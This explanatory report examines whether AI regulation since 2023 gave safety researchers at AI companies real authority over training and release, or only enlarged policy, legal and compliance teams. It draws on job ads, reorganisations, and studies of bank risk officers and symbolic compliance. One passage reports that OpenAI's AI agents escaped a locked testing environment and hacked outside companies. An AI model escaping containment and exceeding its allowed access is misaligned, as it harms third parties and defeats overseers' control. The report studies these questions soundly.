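# Policy and compliance hiring and the authority of safety researchers at AI companies

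## Policy, compliance and safety research as different jobs

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ some people to deal with governments and the law, and others to find out whether the models are dangerous. Since 2023, as governments moved to regulate AI, these companies have hired many lobbyists, lawyers and compliance officers. People often cite that hiring as evidence that regulation gave safety more weight in the companies' decisions about what to train and release.

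The last step, from hiring to authority for safety researchers, needs separate evidence. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026), a typical piece of hiring news, reports that OpenAI made three hires for state policy. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs came from Meta to take the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan took state policy on cyber defence. Curi connects the hires to a wave of state bills, so the step from regulation to hiring seems sound. But none of the three jobs, as Curi describes them, involves deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Curi also reports that OpenAI successfully influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York, and a company can hire policy staff to change laws as well as to comply with them.

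Hiring policy and compliance staff could give safety researchers more authority. For instance, a lawyer might tell executives that a release would be illegal until the researchers finish their tests. Evidence of this would include a delayed release, an altered training run or a new rule about who has to sign off. Growth in policy and compliance staff is weak evidence by itself. A company could also give five researchers a veto without employing any lobbyists.

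In this report, policy and compliance staff are people who work in government affairs (informing and influencing lawmakers and officials, including by lobbying), legal work, or compliance (making sure the company follows the law and its own published rules, and showing that it does). Technical safety researchers study, test or reduce dangerous capabilities and behaviour in the models. Trust and safety staff, who enforce rules on how people use a model, don't fit well in either group.

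### A week in each job

Job advertisements are the best public guide to the daily work of policy, compliance and safety research staff, but they describe what a company wants done, which may differ from what the person hired ends up doing.

Government affairs staff spend much of the week with people outside the company. In late 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations* in Washington, whose duties include building coalitions, managing relationships with members of Congress and agency leaders, and supporting federal candidates whose positions fit the company's view of responsible AI. Someone in this job might brief a committee's staff one day and tell executives in a memo which bill has the votes on another. Anthropic asked for at least fifteen years' experience and wanted "an operator and strategist, not a subject matter expert". Government affairs teams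 produce policy proposals, campaigns and political intelligence, and usually report to a head of policy or global affairs. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's top lobbyist, and Sarah Heck became Anthropic's Head of Public Policy in March 2026.

The lawyers read statutes and tell their colleagues how to comply with them. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* turns the European Union's AI Act and various online safety laws into requirements that product and engineering teams can follow. Much of the work is answering other people's questions, and the rest is drafting. In-house lawyers usually report to a general counsel. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* is responsible for the published safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reporting that US rules require. So a public document about catastrophic risk can be a lawyer's product, even if researchers supplied its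 content.

Compliance staff check whether the company follows the rules and keep the evidence. Anthropic's *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* role covers writing internal policies, testing whether controls work, training employees, following up on unresolved problems until they are fixed, and building dashboards for leaders. The lead reports to a Head of Integrity & Compliance, whose other teams handle privacy, regulatory programmes and corporate compliance. Not all of this work comes from AI regulation, since the lead also coordinates answers to the compliance questions that customers and investors ask before signing a deal.

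Anthropic's trust and safety team is called Safeguards. Its staff investigate abusive accounts, write the rules for users and run classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. In an ad for a Safeguards manager, Anthropic describes a launch-day "war room" in which the manager coordinates monitoring, fixes problems with classifiers and has procedures ready for rolling back a release. Technology companies often put such teams under product or operations leaders, though Safeguards has its own engineers and product managers.

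Dangerous-capability testing starts earlier, before the model is public. Testers build evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. They run these on new models, then attack the company's safeguards to see whether they hold, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes the Preparedness team's work as measurement, mitigation and coordination. Coordination means maintaining the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks, and getting other teams to meet its targets. This work produces test results, threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm) and safeguards. OpenAI's leads for these risks report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a spokesperson's statement in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

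Alignment researchers work on what a model tends to do, while capability testers mostly examine what it could do. The post described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* involves training models, designing tests for failures such as hidden actions or gaming a reward, and checking whether a method still works as models grow. The team also trains models to confess, which means reporting where an answer fell short after giving it. It produces papers and training techniques, some of which go into released models. OpenAI has alignment researchers in two parts of the company. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) describes a post in the Research department, while *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes one in Safety Systems, the division that handles evaluations and safeguards.

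### Jobs that straddle the line

Policy and compliance staff are hard to count separately from safety researchers because many jobs don't fit neatly into either group. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "policy", which can refer to government policy, rules for users, or rules for a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, which sits in Safety Systems, uses the last meaning. Anthropic's *Join our team*, an early-2026 list of openings, includes a Policy Manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives and another for harmful persuasion. Neither is a lobbying job. The work in Anthropic's *Cyber Harms Technical Policy Manager* includes leading technical specialists and designing capability evaluations, which makes the person a safety tester.

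Other jobs combine policy and technical work. People sometimes call this area technical governance, which means using knowledge of how models work to write standards or help governments test models. Anthropic's *Technical Policy Lead for Government and Third-Party Safety Partnerships* is "a hybrid role" that connects the company's policy, red-team, alignment and legal staff with government safety institutes and outside evaluators. The person in Anthropic's *Product Public Policy, Model Development and Research* role handles the public policy side of every major model release. They also turn parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on severe risks, into proposals for legislation. This person works close to releases, but their task is to position those releases with policymakers.

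Some legal jobs also involve safety work. Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Safety* is the first lawyer colleagues call when a model behaves badly or a security problem appears, and the company's ad for a regulatory counsel lists familiarity with capability testing as an advantage. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks risks, safeguards and decision points before each launch, with input from researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff, but the post is neither a legal nor a research one. OpenAI lists its *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* job under Marketing.

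Whole teams also move between departments. Anthropic described its Frontier Red Team as a technical research team within its Policy organisation in an early 2026 job ad, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. In March the company announced that the team would join a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, while Public Policy would expand separately. A count of Policy staff in January would have included people who test models for dangerous abilities. A count in April would have left them out and shown a fall in policy staff, even if nobody had left the company. Counts by department, job title and actual duties can therefore give three different totals.

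### Five steps of authority

Authority here means the power to shape, delay or stop a decision to start, continue or stop training a model, or to release it inside or outside the company. Safety researchers can be numerous and attend the meetings where these decisions are made without having this authority. The scale below is for comparing companies. None of them uses it, and the examples are invented.

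1. **Not consulted.** The testers learn about the release from the company blog.
2. **Consulted.** A product director listens to the testers' worries for an hour and ships on Thursday as planned.
3. **Must give a written recommendation.** The launch cannot go ahead without the testers' memo; the memo advises waiting, and the chief executive reads it and launches.
4. **Must approve, but executives can overrule.** The head of testing refuses to sign, everything stops, and two days later the chief executive overrides the refusal.
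5. **Must approve, and executives cannot overrule.** The head of testing refuses to sign, and the model stays unreleased until she changes her mind or the board changes the rule.

The largest jump is probably from step 3 to step 4, because the default changes from release to no release. At step 3 an executive can let the release go ahead by doing nothing about the researchers' objection, but at step 4 the executive has to overrule a colleague, perhaps in writing.

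A group can be at different steps for different decisions. A company might need the group's approval for public releases but tell it about training runs only after they start. The scale measures formal rights, not personal influence. A chief executive may listen more to one trusted researcher at step 2 than to a committee at step 3.

Job ads rarely show which step applies. The three ads below describe informing, shaping or driving decisions, which is less than approving them. One duty in OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* is to make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", which fits step 2 or 3. Anthropic wants its red-team scientist to "shape" decisions on products and training, which could be step 2. The Safeguards manager's launch-day duties include "driving go/no-go calls", the strongest phrase of the three, but this may only mean making sure that someone else decides.

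### Why headcount, budget and authority come apart

Doubling a testing team lets a company run more tests, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. A one-sentence change to the company's rules can move the same team from step 2 to step 4 without any new hires, and a later change can reverse that.

Salaries are no better a guide to who can stop a launch. The advertised salary for Anthropic's red-team scientist runs up to $850,000, about three times the salary for the post that handles the policy side of model releases. A company could therefore employ fewer researchers than policy staff and still spend more on them. OpenAI's safety program manager, who tracks the decision points before every launch, has an advertised range of $162,000 to $240,000, well below the ranges for the lawyers.

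A group's standing includes its authority as well as its resources, its access to leaders and its security from being dissolved. OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 shows how standing can come into question even when headcount doesn't change. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that the company's safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to Constantin, nobody appeared to have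 lost a job, but no single team now had a complete overview.

A headcount would have shown almost no change. The reporting line alone can't show whether the researchers' standing fell. Working under a research executive might bring safety staff closer to the people who start training runs, but it might equally leave them answering to someone the company judges by how fast its models improve. Neither account shows whether anyone gained or lost the right to stop a release.

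### Regulation from 2023 to late 2026

- **2023.** In July seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November.
- **2024.** The EU's AI Act entered into force in August. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the largest models.
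- **2025.** President Trump revoked Biden's order in January. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August. Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December. That same month Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- **2026.** SB 53 took effect on 1 January. In Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company, which had endorsed the bill, described its requirements on catastrophic risk as the first of their kind in the country. By October members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills relating to AI, according to a tally in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog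 group. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Their positions varied, and some companies favoured more oversight.

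## The view that regulation strengthened safety researchers

People who hold this view argue that competition weakens safety researchers. An AI company can promise to test its models thoroughly and hold back the dangerous ones, but the promise becomes harder to keep as rivals speed up. The researchers who run the tests lose influence each time an executive decides that the company can't wait. A law could stop this by putting the same duty on every large company. Companies would then hire lawyers and compliance staff to carry out the duty, and the researchers would gain influence because the duty concerns their work.

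Anthropic has made a similar argument. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that without the law companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". In December, when it published the compliance framework that the law requires, Anthropic added that safety commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The company has an interest here, since by its own account SB 53 mostly formalises what it already did. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, expressed a similar hope about SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. They wrote that with appropriate regulation OpenAI "may yet live up to its mission statement of building AGI safely".

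Anthropic wrote about programmes and commitments, and Saunders and Kokotajlo about a hope. None of these statements is about who makes decisions inside the company. A law would give researchers more authority only through some mechanism, and four are plausible.

### A promise that is costly to drop

Suppose a company's voluntary policy requires testers to check, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Without a law, an executive can skip the check or drop the requirement, and the worst result is bad press. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The think tank Brookings describes this as a change from self-regulation to "concrete duties and penalties for violations". Skipping the check might now be illegal, and dropping the requirement means publishing a weaker framework that anyone can compare with the old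 one. So the company keeps the check, and the testers remain part of the release process.

If this works, companies should weaken their commitments less often after 1 January 2026, when the law took effect, and should explain why when they do. An early test came on 24 February, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report the company's reasoning that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public Risk Reports.

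This fits the word "quietly" but little else in the claim. Anthropic dropped the promise publicly and explained why, which it might have done without any law. SB 53 didn't protect the promise, because Anthropic had put its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The promise was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections, and they had already thought a real pause unlikely.

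This route could also backfire. If a company is legally required to keep its published promises, its lawyers have a reason to recommend modest ones.

### Test results that only researchers can supply

Before deploying a powerful new model, a company covered by SB 53 has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. It also has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident. The compliance officer who prepares these documents probably can't tell whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, so she asks the testers. Late test results would delay the summary and, in principle, the model's release, so other departments now care about the testers' deadline. That helps the testers when they ask for computing time or another engineer.

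This is the most direct way compliance hiring helps researchers, because each new compliance officer needs their results. If so, testing budgets should grow along with compliance teams, launch schedules should reserve time for tests, and at least a few releases should be delayed because a test was unfinished.

Some support for this view comes from a critic of stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The critic, Kimura, told Fortune (2026) that companies would need teams, technology, internal policies and review committees, and that "all of these things slow down development". Kimura was warning about costs for small developers, but someone who wants safety staff to be able to slow development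 could see the delay as the law working. However, Kimura was predicting the effects of an amendment that has not yet delayed any model.

The weakness in this argument is that a company can need researchers' results without needing their agreement. Even if the summary is accurate, alarming and on time, the company can still release the model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. This route could move researchers up the five-step scale from being consulted to having to give a written recommendation, but not to having a veto.

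### Leaders who fear a stricter law

A bill can also strengthen safety researchers before it becomes law. When legislators are considering a strict bill, a chief executive wants them to believe that the company already behaves well. A safety researcher who resigns in protest, or tells a reporter that the company ignored a test, does a lot of damage then. The executive therefore has a reason to settle a researcher's complaint before it gets that far, perhaps by delaying a release.

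If leaders respond this way, researchers should win more disputes while legislatures are advancing strict bills and fewer once the threat of regulation recedes, such as after Newsom's veto in September 2024. Nobody outside the companies has the records to check this. The most visible sign of leaders responding to political pressure is OpenAI's change of position on SB 53. In 2025 the company pushed for fewer state requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that by August 2026 it wanted the law strengthened, and that Lehane, its top lobbyist, wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing.

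An accident explains the timing at least as well. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August, and OpenAI called for stronger rules on 21 August. A third explanation is commercial. Kimura argued that the added expense could protect established companies such as OpenAI from newer competitors.

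Even a leader who wants a good safety record can get one without giving up any control. Publishing more research might impress legislators as much as letting a researcher block a launch, and the company loses less by it.

### A law to cite in an argument

A researcher may think a model needs two more weeks of testing when the product director disagrees. If the dispute is only about judgement, the director usually has the advantage of higher rank. With a law in force, the researcher can say that releasing the model now would break the company's published framework. If a company lawyer agrees, the director has to decide whether to risk a penalty. Growth in the legal team could therefore help researchers who never meet a regulator.

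SB 53 also gives the researcher another way to raise concerns. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, explain that the law protects employees from retaliation for blowing the whistle inside the company or to California's attorney general. They think the protections aren't good enough as written, though the state could improve them through its interpretation. A researcher might benefit even if she never files a complaint, because the director knows that she could.

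There seem to be no public first-hand accounts from current or former safety staff of a dispute that a law helped them win, so the most direct of the four routes appears to have no documented case. Saunders and Kokotajlo were writing about a bill that had not passed. If laws were helping researchers win disputes, some of them would presumably say so, at least after leaving. But the lack of accounts is only weak evidence against this route, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and employees have good reasons not to describe confidential disputes.

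### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

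OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a tally that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Many signers worked on safety, including OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. But the copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) also includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a recruiter and an account executive, so it isn't a poll of safety researchers.

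Several signers added comments about the pressure inside their companies. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". His colleague Jeremy Hadfield had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Francesca Surraco, also at Anthropic, called for binding regulation because the risks were "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone".

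These comments support the first premise of the view, that competition wears down voluntary safety work and only an outside authority can prevent this. They give less support to the claim that regulation has already strengthened researchers. Perez and Hadfield wrote seven months after SB 53 took effect and described the problem as ongoing. The letter isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because the signers were mostly worried about the speed of the whole industry. A researcher with a veto over her own company's releases could still have signed it, since her veto wouldn't slow other companies.

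### Risk officers at American banks

Because there is so little evidence from AI companies, supporters of the view can look to industries with longer records. Banks are a natural comparison because they employ both traders who profit from taking risks and risk managers whose job is to restrain them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009 they built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combines six measures, four of them about the chief risk officer, the official in charge of risk across the whole bank:

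- whether the bank had such an officer;
- whether the officer held executive rank;
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

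For the outcome they used tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. They then estimated, for bank *j* in year *t*:

Tail risk(*j*, *t*) = α + β × Index(*j*, *t*−1) + γ × Controls(*j*, *t*−1) + fixed effects

The controls include size, profitability and bad loans. A negative β means that banks with stronger risk management one year had smaller extreme losses the next. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a one standard deviation rise in the risk management index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in the simplest version of the model, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank only with itself in other years. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

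The index doesn't count employees, so a bank with hundreds of junior risk analysts and a poorly paid chief risk officer would score badly. Many banks had a chief risk officer but didn't give the officer a high position. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, and by 2008 all of them did, but even in 2009 the officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5%. So the study supports a claim about the power of the person in charge, not about the size of the department. It doesn't quite measure authority in the strict sense, because rank and pay are only signs of power, and none of the six measures records whether the officer could block a trade.

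When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the board's oversight. The study also examines only the link between strong risk officers and lower risk, and doesn't show that regulation made the officers strong. The index rose fastest in 2000, shortly after a financial crisis in Russia and a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks.

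### Diversity staff in American workplaces

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) comes closer to testing the effect of regulation itself. It examines which corporate diversity programmes led to more women and black people in management. The study combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with the workforce reports those employers filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme.

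The programmes that worked best made a particular person or group responsible for the result. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the same odds by 11%, 13% and 14% respectively. Diversity training had no clear benefit for any of the three groups, and the odds for black women fell by 7%. The absolute changes were small. For example, a committee raised the share of black women among managers from about 1.4% to 1.8%.

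Here too the measure was whether a workplace had the staff or the committee, not how many people worked on diversity. Kalev and colleagues remark that the committees succeeded while "requiring neither additional staff nor expensive consultants". Having an in-house lawyer, the closest thing in the study to legal hiring, raised the odds for white women and slightly lowered them for black women.

The findings on regulation are the most useful for AI. Companies with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules, which said that the responsible official must have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". A federal compliance review raised white women's and black men's odds of being in management by about 8% each, but becoming a contractor did not by itself increase diversity in management. Training also worked better at contractors, where both groups' odds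 rose after it. Yet diversity staff did less for black women and black men at contractors than elsewhere, so federal oversight didn't strengthen every programme.

### Do these results carry over to AI companies?

One reason for doubt is that a cautious bank might promote its risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself, which removes lasting differences in caution. They also used changes at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's index, which should remove changes in its own willingness to take risks. The result held, and they concluded that such changes couldn't explain all of it. Nobody can repeat the exercise for AI, because only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, according to a Brookings estimate.

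Regulation could also give more power to a senior executive without giving any to the researchers who run the tests. A chief risk officer is such an executive, and the nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Supporters can reply that this officer depends on the researchers' results and might well be a researcher, but then the benefit depends on whom the company appoints.

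Competition may also be fiercer in AI. A bank that turns down a risky trade loses the profit on that trade, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it feared losing its place at the frontier. But the difference is probably one of degree. Bank traders had large bonuses at stake, and outside the crisis years, shares in banks with strong risk management did no better than shares in other banks, so investors did not reward those banks for their restraint either.

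The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Banks had supervisors throughout the period, and the employers in the diversity study faced compliance reviews and lawsuits, while SB 53 is less than a year old. Supporters can answer that enforcement takes time to build, and the diversity study gives some reason to expect results once it does. The same evidence suggests that a legal duty would change little if officials rarely checked compliance.

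## The view that regulation enlarged only policy and compliance work

Many people accept that regulation led AI companies to hire lawyers, lobbyists and compliance officers, but doubt that safety researchers gained anything from it. Their reasons lead to different predictions. If the two groups grew for separate reasons, the researchers' influence can't be inferred from the number of lawyers. If compliance work displaces safety judgement, researchers should lose influence as the legal team grows. And if companies hire policy staff mainly to change the rules, a growing policy team is a sign of resistance or self-interest.

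### Separate reasons for hiring

Suppose a company hires ten lawyers and ten alignment researchers in the year the EU's AI Act starts to apply. It hires the lawyers because of the Act, but it may hire the researchers because its newest model cheats on coding tasks and customers have complained. In that case, repealing the Act would put only the lawyers' jobs at risk. A company can also break up a safety team for internal reasons while its legal team keeps growing.

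This version doesn't seem to have a well-known advocate. It is closer to a statistician's default assumption, and it's hard to rule out because the companies' revenue, their models' abilities and the number of AI bills have risen together since 2023.

Regulation probably does cause compliance hiring, as half of this view holds, and the evidence comes from an earlier wave of regulation. Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998) studied 279 American organisations after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws on workplace safety and employee benefits. It used event-history analysis, which estimates how a change such as a new law affects the chance that an organisation will take some step in a given period. The new laws led organisations to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. But the study measured only whether departments were created, so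 it doesn't show whether they ever stopped their organisations from doing anything.

### Offices that exist to be seen

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), is the classic explanation of why an organisation would pay for a department and then not let it change anything. It distinguishes an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, positions and written programmes, from the work people do each day. Society comes to see certain offices as the mark of a responsible organisation, so organisations adopt them for the legitimacy and money they bring, whether or not they achieve anything. But following the rules that come with an office often gets in the way of efficient work, so organisations separate the formal structure from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The office remains, the work goes on as before, and managers avoid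 looking closely at whether the office succeeds, just as a hospital, in the paper's example, treats patients and tries to ignore its cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan expected structures to be more ceremonial where results are hard to judge. An AI company can count a model's paying users but has no comparable measure of its safety. By this reasoning, a safety department is more likely to be ceremonial than a sales department. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar structures but quite different practices. Amodei was describing similar structures when he wrote in October 2025 that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties.

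The 1977 article presents a theory with illustrations, many of them from schools and hospitals, and takes no position on whether decoupling is good or bad for society overall. Outsiders can check its prediction that organisations dependent on appearances will try to keep inspectors out. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has lately done the opposite and begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. That counts somewhat against the idea that its safety work is only for show, though the arrangement is voluntary.

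### Vague laws and what courts accepted

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, applied this thinking to regulation. The Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance looked like. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) uses a survey of 346 organisations to study how they responded. They often created a visible office or a written rule. *Organizations and Law* (2024), an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on Edelman's work, lists three features that leave employers to work out a law's meaning: ambiguity, regulation of procedures, and weak enforcement. An office that survives a legal challenge becomes a model for other employers.

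SB 53 at least partly has the first two features, because each company writes its own framework and most of the duties are procedural. Enforcement is too new to judge.

The result is usually called symbolic compliance, meaning offices and procedures that show attention to a law while leaving core decisions unchanged. American courts often failed to recognise it. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took grievance procedures and antiharassment policies as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. They call this legal endogeneity, because the regulated organisations end up supplying the meaning of the law. In a 2002 harassment case, for instance, a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure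 the plaintiff hadn't used, and a two-hour training session.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), a long review by the law professor Krawiec, makes that case. American law reduces a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec argues that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the signs, reduce its penalties and keep breaking the law.

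The evidence Krawiec gathered on whether such programmes prevent misconduct is thin and mostly discouraging. Over 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code, but when one researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they couldn't give specific examples of their company's code changing what they did. Krawiec found only three large-scale studies of the kind of programme that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. One compared codes of conduct with the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between them. Another found that companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeat violations of workplace safety law, the kind managers are most likely to know about.

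A company with a bad record has more reason to build a compliance programme, so the last result doesn't have to mean that these programmes encourage lawbreaking or hide it. The workplace safety study also covered every feature in the guidelines except the appointment of a specific person responsible for the programme, which is close to what Kalev and colleagues found most effective in workplace diversity programmes. The research is therefore evidence against codes, training sessions and paperwork, but less clearly against giving a named person a job to do. Krawiec herself accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and may use their programmes for that.

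### When the legal minimum becomes the goal

Symbolic compliance leaves safety researchers with roughly the authority they had before. According to the more pessimistic displacement argument, compliance work reduces that authority.

Before any law applies, an executive at a launch meeting might ask the testers whether the model is dangerous, and they might argue about it for an hour. A year later, the law requires a published summary of the risk assessment. A lawyer asks whether the summary is ready, someone says yes, and the meeting moves on to pricing. Only the legal question has a clear answer, so people settle it and feel that they have dealt with safety, without anyone having decided to care less about danger.

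Lawyers can also change what researchers write down. Krawiec describes how, after courts admitted remarks from diversity training sessions as evidence of discrimination, lawyers began advising employers to avoid frank discussion of stereotypes in the sessions and to prepare all materials with a future trial in mind. This reduced employers' legal risk but presumably made the training less useful to everyone else. At an AI company, if a tester wrote that she didn't expect the safeguards to hold, a lawyer might suggest writing "further evaluation may be beneficial" instead, or making a phone call rather than sending a memo. The chief executive would then read a milder warning or receive no written warning.

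Official channels can have a similar effect. In a harassment case against the supermarket chain Publix, an employee had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company couldn't be treated as knowing about the harassment, because the complaints hadn't gone through the channels in its policy. If courts reasoned the same way about AI, an informal warning would carry little legal weight, and the company would decide which channels a warning had to go through to carry more.

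Krawiec also worried about the cost to companies already committed to obeying the law, which still had to buy extra compliance structures in case something went wrong. A careful AI company could similarly end up moving testers from new experiments to documentation.

Krawiec was writing about employment and corporate law, and the argument that displacement is happening at AI companies rests mostly on analogies to fields like these. If it is happening, published safety documents should become vaguer over time and closer to the wording of the statute. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework, which might protect the voluntary policy from these changes while leaving it without legal force.

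Fear of lawsuits can also help the researchers. A memo predicting an accident is very damaging in court if the company ignored it, so once the memo exists, a lawyer has good reason to want the problem fixed. Control of the text is important, because lawyers can do much less to dilute the testers' words if those words must reach the decision-maker unedited. This requirement is a stronger version of the third step on the authority scale, the written recommendation.

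### Hiring to change the rules

Critics from different political camps think AI companies hire policy staff out of self-interest. The best-known charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means an industry gaining control of its own regulation. In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing rules that would hold back smaller competitors. He also accused the company of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed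 with Trump administration*.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a longer reply later that month, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said the company had recruited Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. The Washington Examiner likewise reported that one of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists had worked in Biden's Justice Department and another had been a senior Republican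 staffer on a congressional judiciary committee.

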